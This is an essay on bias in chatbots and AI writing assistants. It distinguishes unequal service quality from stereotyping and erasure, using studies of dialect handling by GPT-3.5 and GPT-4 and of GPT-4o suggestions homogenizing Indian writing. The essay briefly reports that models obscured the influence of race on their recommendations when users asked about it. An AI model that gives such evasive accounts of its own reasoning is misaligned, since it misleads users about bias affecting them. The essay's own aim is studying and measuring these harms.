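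If the tenant then asks for the letter itself, her reading level no longer matters, because the landlord will be reading it. Simply worded requests among the FABLE prompts tended to get simply worded replies, and that mirroring would be a fault here.

If a user writes "I rent a flat in Lagos", a legal answer based on Vermont's law would be useless, so the model should apply the law in Lagos whether or not the user asks it to. A relevant cue like this justifies different content but not more mistakes, and the answer should be judged on whether it is correct for Lagos. A model that makes more mistakes about Nigerian law than about Vermont's still serves this user worse than a tenant in Vermont.

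The model must also interpret the cue correctly. The second tenant mentioned Nigeria as the place she had left, so answering her under Nigerian law would be an error. A chatbot can make such errors easy to catch by naming the law it applied.

Writing in African American English isn't a request for a reply in it. The dialect matters for understanding the question, but much less for wording the answer. In the study by Lucy and colleagues, about as many people thought suggested replies should always adapt to dialect as thought they never should, and one warned that people might find it offensive from an outsider. The 14 participants who spoke African American English were more open to adaptation than the others, but they are too few to represent all speakers.

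Users send a suggested reply as their own words, so a suggestion in stiff standard English may be useless to someone who would never write that way to a friend. Standard English is a safer default for a chatbot's own answers, provided the chatbot interprets the question correctly and switches to another variety when asked. The user can see which variety it is using, so a wrong choice is easy to correct.

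**Fewer options for an older user.** Suppose a 78-year-old asks a chatbot which phone plans are available, and it lists three simple ones. It would have listed ten for a 30-year-old, including the cheapest. The older user didn't ask for a short list, and age is a poor guide to whether someone can compare prices. Everything in the answer may be true, but it leaves out the cheapest plan, which is the most useful thing to know. This kind of omission is also the hardest of these changes to notice, because a user who sees three plans can't tell that there are seven more.

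Asking the chatbot may not help. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, found that several popular models gave racially stereotypical recommendations whether users stated their race or only hinted at it. When users asked about this, the models' replies obscured the influence of race, and the same could happen with age.

Age is sometimes a good reason to shorten a list. If the same user asked about exercises for a bad hip, the chatbot could sensibly leave out jumping and tell the user what it left out and why. Someone who asks for "just the two best plans" should get two, whether they are 78 or 30. Otherwise, the chatbot could start with the three simplest plans and offer to show the other seven.

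## How unequal performance differs from stereotyping and erasure

A chatbot that shows a 78-year-old only three of ten phone plans, leaving out the cheapest, gives poor service. The short list also implies that old people can't compare prices, which is a stereotype. Either problem could occur without the other. If the chatbot had outdated prices for pensioners' plans, older customers would get worse answers without being stereotyped. If it listed all ten plans and suggested asking a grandchild for help, the answer would be complete but condescending.

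Researchers disagree about whether unequal performance belongs in the same category as stereotyping and erasure (leaving out a group, its language or its experience). How they classify it affects what they test for and whom they ask.

### Rival classifications

Gallegos and colleagues list disparate performance as a representational harm, alongside stereotyping and erasure. The best reason for doing so is that language is closely tied to identity and status. They point out that deciding which forms of language are correct can help people justify treating some groups as inferior. Software that labelled a tweet containing "he woke af" as Danish failed to recognise an American dialect as English, which looks a lot like erasure.

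The wrong deadline in the second tenant's letter fits the category of representational harm less well. The survey describes these harms as "denigrating and subordinating attitudes towards a social group", and a wrong date doesn't express an attitude towards anyone.

The grouping comes partly from an earlier survey, *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020), which sorted 146 papers on bias in language software by the harms they discussed. The survey put differences in performance under "other representational harms", together with insulting language and language that misstates how common a group is. According to a footnote, the papers differed mainly in whether they dealt with stereotyping, and most of the rest were too unclear to sort further. The category was therefore a practical way to sort vague papers, so it is weak evidence that poor performance is a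 kind of portrayal.

Blodgett and colleagues argue that representational harms matter in their own right. A stereotype can do damage even if nobody loses a job over it, because language helps to maintain social hierarchies. Many researchers had instead justified studying stereotypes by imagining later effects, for instance on software that filters résumés, without measuring those effects.

Solaiman and colleagues separate disparate performance from representational harms, as Rauh and colleagues do with their category of capability fairness. The best reason to separate them is that they require different tests. Tests for representational harm check for stereotypes, harmful associations and toxic language, so they would miss an answer that gives a wrong deadline. Finding that kind of error requires comparing how accurate the answers are for each group.

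A third option is to call unequal performance a quality-of-service harm, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* does, following Shelby and colleagues (2023). The term makes clear who loses and what they lose. But the survey applies it only to users, which leaves out people like Emily, the subject of Lakisha's thin reference letter.

The same survey, drawing on Chien and Danks (2024), counts negative or skewed portrayals of a group as representational harms. These include stereotypes, erasure, cultural misrepresentation and essentialist language, which treats a group's members as sharing one fixed nature. Because the category includes skewed portrayals, a portrayal can count as harmful without being hostile.

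*Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (Smith, Fleisig and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth option by calling unequal service an allocational harm. This makes sense if useful answers are a resource like credit or housing. However, the paper also uses "quality of service harm" for a chatbot that won't reply in a user's own variety of English, so it classifies similar problems in two ways.

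Some of this disagreement disappears if we treat harms as effects of a text rather than properties of it. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) defines representational harms as the real-world effects of particular system behaviours. One behaviour can have several effects. The second tenant's letter could waste her time, cost her the deposit and, if she saw the first tenant's letter, convince her that people like her get brushed off. These would be, respectively, a quality-of-service harm, an allocational harm and a representational harm.

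### Three possible dividing lines

Whether a harm is visible in a single output doesn't separate unequal performance from stereotyping and erasure, though it helps a researcher decide how many outputs to collect. A gap between two tenants' letters is visible only when the letters are compared, but a housing lawyer could spot the wrong deadline without seeing any other letter. A slur is also visible in a single output, while stereotypes often appear only in a large set, like the 70 nurses among the publisher's 100 Nigerian characters. Erasure is nearly always visible only in a set, since no single story can include everyone.

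Another way to distinguish these harms is by who suffers them. Poor service hurts the user, such as a student who gets wrong answers in Amharic, while a bad portrayal hurts the people portrayed, such as Nigerians who never use the publisher's chatbot. This distinction fails when the user is also the person portrayed. For example, Claude 3 Opus told a user that some terminology seemed outside the experience of someone from a small village, which insulted the user and left them without an answer.

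The most useful test is whether the fault lies in how well the output does its task or in what it conveys about a group. A researcher can apply it by asking whether doing the task better would resolve the complaint. If a chatbot gives a tenant the wrong deadline and leaves out details she needs, correcting the deadline and adding the details would resolve her complaint, so the fault is unequal performance. If every Nigerian in a set of stories is a fraudster, better plots and livelier dialogue wouldn't help, because the complaint is about how the stories represent Nigerians.

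This test is also limited when the task is to portray people. The quality of a description of Ibadan or a story about Nigerians depends partly on how well it portrays its subject, so a single fault can be both poor performance and a representational harm.

### Hard cases

Suppose the publisher's next 100 stories about Nigerians all feature criminals, but each commits a different crime, such as forging paintings or smuggling diesel. If a researcher sorts the stories by crime, the chance that two stories drawn at random with replacement differ is 0.99. If she sorts them by whether the main character obeys the law, the chance is zero. The stories might be gripping, and they would pass a diversity test based on plots. The main harm is representational, though a publisher that wanted a fair picture for schoolchildren also got poor service.

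Now suppose all 100 stories are about a brilliant surgeon who rises from poverty. Gallegos and colleagues define stereotyping as negative generalisations, so by their definition these stories contain none. They still count as representational harm under the broader definition, which includes skewed and essentialist portrayals. GPT-3.5's interchangeable Black heroes, who shattered stereotypes with their compassion, are a real example of this repetitive praise. The poor service is easier to establish than the representational harm, because the publisher can't sell one plot 100 times, while readers may disagree about whether constant praise harms anyone.

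A thin answer usually serves the user better than no answer. Someone moving to Ibadan at least learns that it has a university. But a thin answer can look complete, and the user may conclude that there is little else to know. "I don't know much about Ibadan, so try a local newspaper" contains fewer facts but might be more helpful. A single admission of ignorance hardly erases the people of Ibadan. It becomes erasure if the chatbot describes American towns in detail but offers only empty phrases or apologies when asked about most African cities.

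The last case is correcting a user's dialect. A Singaporean asks a chatbot to shorten a text message to her brother, and it returns a shorter message in standard English. She asked only for fewer words, so the chatbot did the task badly. It also removed her way of speaking, which fits the definition of erasure. If she had asked for help preparing a job application in standard English, the same changes would have served her well.

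Smith and colleagues would still see a broader problem with the job application. They describe standard language ideology, the belief that some varieties of a language, usually those of high-status groups, are better than others. Linguists reject this belief because all varieties are equally capable of expression. If chatbots understand standard American English best and answer everyone in it, users may come to see it as the correct way to write. Speakers of other varieties then have a reason to switch to it, which makes their own varieties seem even less legitimate.

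A standard variety can also help people from different places understand one another, and can make education and administration easier. Smith and colleagues reply that these benefits have never been evenly shared. They also accept that a chatbot that writes in a dialect may caricature it or help outsiders pose as members of the community. They conclude that no single behaviour is right for every chatbot. But the chatbot should clearly keep the dialect in the text message, because the user supplied it herself and didn't ask for a change.

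### Why homogeneity bias is both

Homogeneity bias, which earlier experiments measured with embeddings and one-word answers, is both a shortfall in diversity and a way of misrepresenting people. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* explains how it can be both, using a framework that distinguishes four aims a task can have and evaluating variation according to the task's aim.

| Aim | Is variation welcome? | Typical failure | Name in the framework |
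|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | No | Made-up or inconsistent facts | Madness |
| Usefulness to the user, as in creative writing | Usually | Repetitive ideas | Magic |
| Fair representation | Yes | Erasure and stereotyping | Sin |
| Safety | No | Breaking a rule when someone rewords the request | Heaven |

A request can have several aims. When someone asks how to manage severe chronic pain, the drug facts and safe doses should never vary, but the answer should offer a range of treatments.

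The publisher wants stories that are both interesting and fair, so a set with 70 nurses fails to meet either aim. Under the framework, these aims require different kinds of variation. Usefulness requires new ideas, while fair representation requires covering the range of people in a group. A set of a hundred stories could meet one requirement without the other, either by having original plots that are all about nurses or by having a realistic mix of jobs but reusing one plot.

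The framework leaves some cases ambiguous. It puts models' weaker knowledge of non-Western countries under fair representation, where variation is welcome. But a question about what Ethiopian children eat as a snack has a limited set of correct answers, so by the framework's own logic it also belongs under factual accuracy, where variation is a fault. A wrong answer is poor performance for the person who asked. If the model keeps giving American answers to questions about Ethiopia, it also leaves Ethiopians out.

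### Native speakers rate ChatGPT

*Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) measured both kinds of harm in the same replies. The study used messages by native speakers of ten varieties of English, mostly taken from letters, social media and text messages. The varieties were standard American, standard British, African American, Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean English.

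They first checked whether GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies kept the distinctive features of each variety. For each variety they chose ten features, such as leaving out "a" in the Kenyan English sentence "All I wish you is happy stay", and counted them in about 50 messages and the replies. For American English, the replies had 78% as many of these features as the messages, and for British English they had 72%. The figure was between 10% and 16% for Indian, Nigerian and Kenyan English, and between 2% and 4% for the other five varieties.

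GPT-3.5 mostly wrote American English to everyone, so the nine British features that survived in its replies aren't evidence that it imitated British users well. Eight of the nine are also normal in American English and would appear in its replies anyway. British spelling was in 45% of the British messages but only about 5% of the replies.

The researchers then asked native speakers to rate replies to messages in their own variety. At least 11 people per variety rated a total of 879 examples. They used five-point scales for nine qualities, including how well the reply understood the message and whether it was stereotyping, demeaning or condescending. Some replies came from GPT-3.5 with no special instructions, and others from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with instructions to match the message's style. The table gives average differences in ratings for the eight non-standard varieties.

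| Quality | Compared with standard varieties (GPT-3.5, no imitation) | Effect of telling GPT-3.5 to imitate | GPT-4 compared with GPT-3.5 (both imitating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | −9% | −6% | +10% |
| Stereotyping | +19% | +10% | +14% |
| Demeaning content | +25% | No significant change | +1% |
| Condescension | +15% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Warmth | Similar | No significant change | +7% |

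In the first comparison, speakers of non-standard varieties received worse service and worse representation. Telling GPT-3.5 to imitate those varieties made both worse. When GPT-4 imitated them, its replies showed better comprehension but more stereotyping than GPT-3.5's. A model can therefore serve a group better while portraying it worse, which is a strong reason to measure service and representation separately.

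Levelling down can also happen with portrayals. With GPT-4, the gap in stereotyping between standard and non-standard varieties narrowed, but only because stereotyping rose by 39% for the standard varieties.

Speakers of every non-standard variety except African American English found the replies more stereotyping than speakers of standard English did. However, replies to the non-standard varieties were rated about 10% higher for respect on average, perhaps because some raters considered standard English more respectful.

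The percentages may make the differences sound larger than they were. On a five-point scale, a 25% rise could be a change from 1.6 to 2.0. Nobody rated replies to two varieties side by side, so part of each gap could come from groups using the scale differently. The messages also came from different kinds of sources, and most raters lived in Europe or North America, including many who speak varieties from elsewhere. Both models are old, and current models may not have gaps of the same size.

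### Indian and American writers with the same assistant

In the experiment by Fleisig and colleagues, the chatbot wrote the replies, but a writing assistant can also change what people write themselves. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) tested this with 60 Indian and 58 American writers. Each wrote at least 50 words in English on a favourite food, celebrity and festival, plus an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote without AI help, while others saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o and could press a key to accept them.

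| | Indian writers | American writers |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task without suggestions | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Average time per task with suggestions | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Time saved | 35% | 30% |
| Suggestions accepted | 25% | 19% |
| Share of final text from suggestions | 53% | 42% |

The Indian writers saved at least as much time with the suggestions as the Americans did, and the difference was not significant. The abstract states that Americans had greater gains in efficiency, but they did better only on a measure of productivity per accepted suggestion.

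That measure is a poor test of who benefited, because it divides a person's total writing speed by the number of suggestions they accepted. If two people both write 0.4 words per second, one after accepting two suggestions and the other after accepting four, their scores are 0.2 and 0.1, even if both would have written at the same speed without help. Indian writers accepted more suggestions, so their scores would tend to be lower even if they benefited as much. Agarwal and colleagues excluded essays with more than seven accepted suggestions, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

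They also report that Indian writers had to edit suggestions more often, in 63.5% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for American writers. Their significance test treated 100 random resamples of each group's tasks as data, the same kind of mistake that seems to have affected Lee and Lai's replication test. With 144 Indian and 116 American tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points, so a 4-point gap could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of a quality-of-service harm.

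Its evidence that the suggestions changed Indian writing is better. The average cosine similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. A simple classifier could tell which country a writer came from 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails, which contained few obvious clues such as festivals or dishes, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60.0%. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55% of the time.

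To see which group's writing moved towards the other's, the researchers compared essays written with suggestions in one country to essays written without them in the other. Suggestions brought Indian writing closer to ordinary American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing closer to ordinary Indian writing by 0.12. Both groups were probably moving towards GPT-4o's style, which is closer to American writing. Indian writers also took more of their text from the suggestions, which could explain part of the difference. Agarwal and colleagues consider this heavier use part of the effect, because real users in India may also rely on such tools more. Grammar correction doesn't seem to explain the difference, since errors fell by a similar amount in both groups.

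The essays also show how detail can disappear. One Indian participant who wrote alone described chicken biryani in the Malabar style, with nutmeg, raita, lemon pickle and a date chutney. Another, writing with suggestions, praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices". The second essay is less rich as writing and less specific about Indian food, so it shows both poorer performance and erasure.

These examples need some caution. The researchers report that essays about Diwali written with suggestions lacked details such as firecrackers, yet the example they print mentions fireworks and the traditional lamps. They compared different people, so nobody knows what the second participant would have written about biryani without suggestions. The effect on choice of subject is also uncertain because the numbers are tiny. Indians chose sushi as a favourite food in three essays written with suggestions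 and in none written without them.

If the effect on style is real, the writers would have had trouble noticing it, because they finished sooner and accepted suggestions by choice. Measuring their satisfaction or speed would have indicated good service without detecting any loss of Indian writing styles.

### Measures, judges and remedies

Naming the harm first makes it easier to choose a suitable measure. Blodgett and colleagues found that 30 of the 146 papers gave allocational harms as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Research on unequal performance can have the same mismatch between motivation and method. A researcher worried about poor service should measure whether each group's tasks succeed, while one worried about stereotyping or erasure needs to examine what the outputs convey about people, usually across many outputs.

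The two harms also need different judges. A housing lawyer can check the tenant's letter, and the tenant can say whether she would send it. Neither is well placed to decide whether 100 stories are fair to Nigerians. Nigerians are better placed, but they won't all agree. In Fleisig and colleagues' study, one Nigerian speaker was glad that ChatGPT was almost responding like "people like me", while another felt a bit stereotyped. An average rating alone would hide this disagreement.

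For some outputs, a researcher needs both kinds of judge. Someone planning a move could rate how useful a description of Ibadan is, and residents could say what it leaves out. Smith and colleagues go further and argue that communities should have a say in how systems use their language, because a few companies now make these decisions. They recommend that developers test for harms by language variety, as they do by race and gender.

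A remedy for one harm can worsen the other. Making GPT-3.5 write in the user's dialect, a possible remedy for unequal service, lowered comprehension and increased stereotyping. Banning dialect from a chatbot's replies would prevent caricatures, but it would also deny dialect replies to speakers who want them. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* gives a medical example in which removing a patient's age or race from the prompt can prevent stereotyped answers but can also make a diagnosis less accurate when those facts are relevant.

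Such conflicts often come from applying one rule to every request. A chatbot that answers in standard English by default can still leave a user's dialect alone when it edits her text. For the writing assistant, Agarwal and colleagues suggest asking users for samples of their writing, so that suggestions follow their style instead of a national average, but they haven't tested this. A fair test would measure how much time each group saves and whether Indian and American essays remain as different as they were without suggestions.
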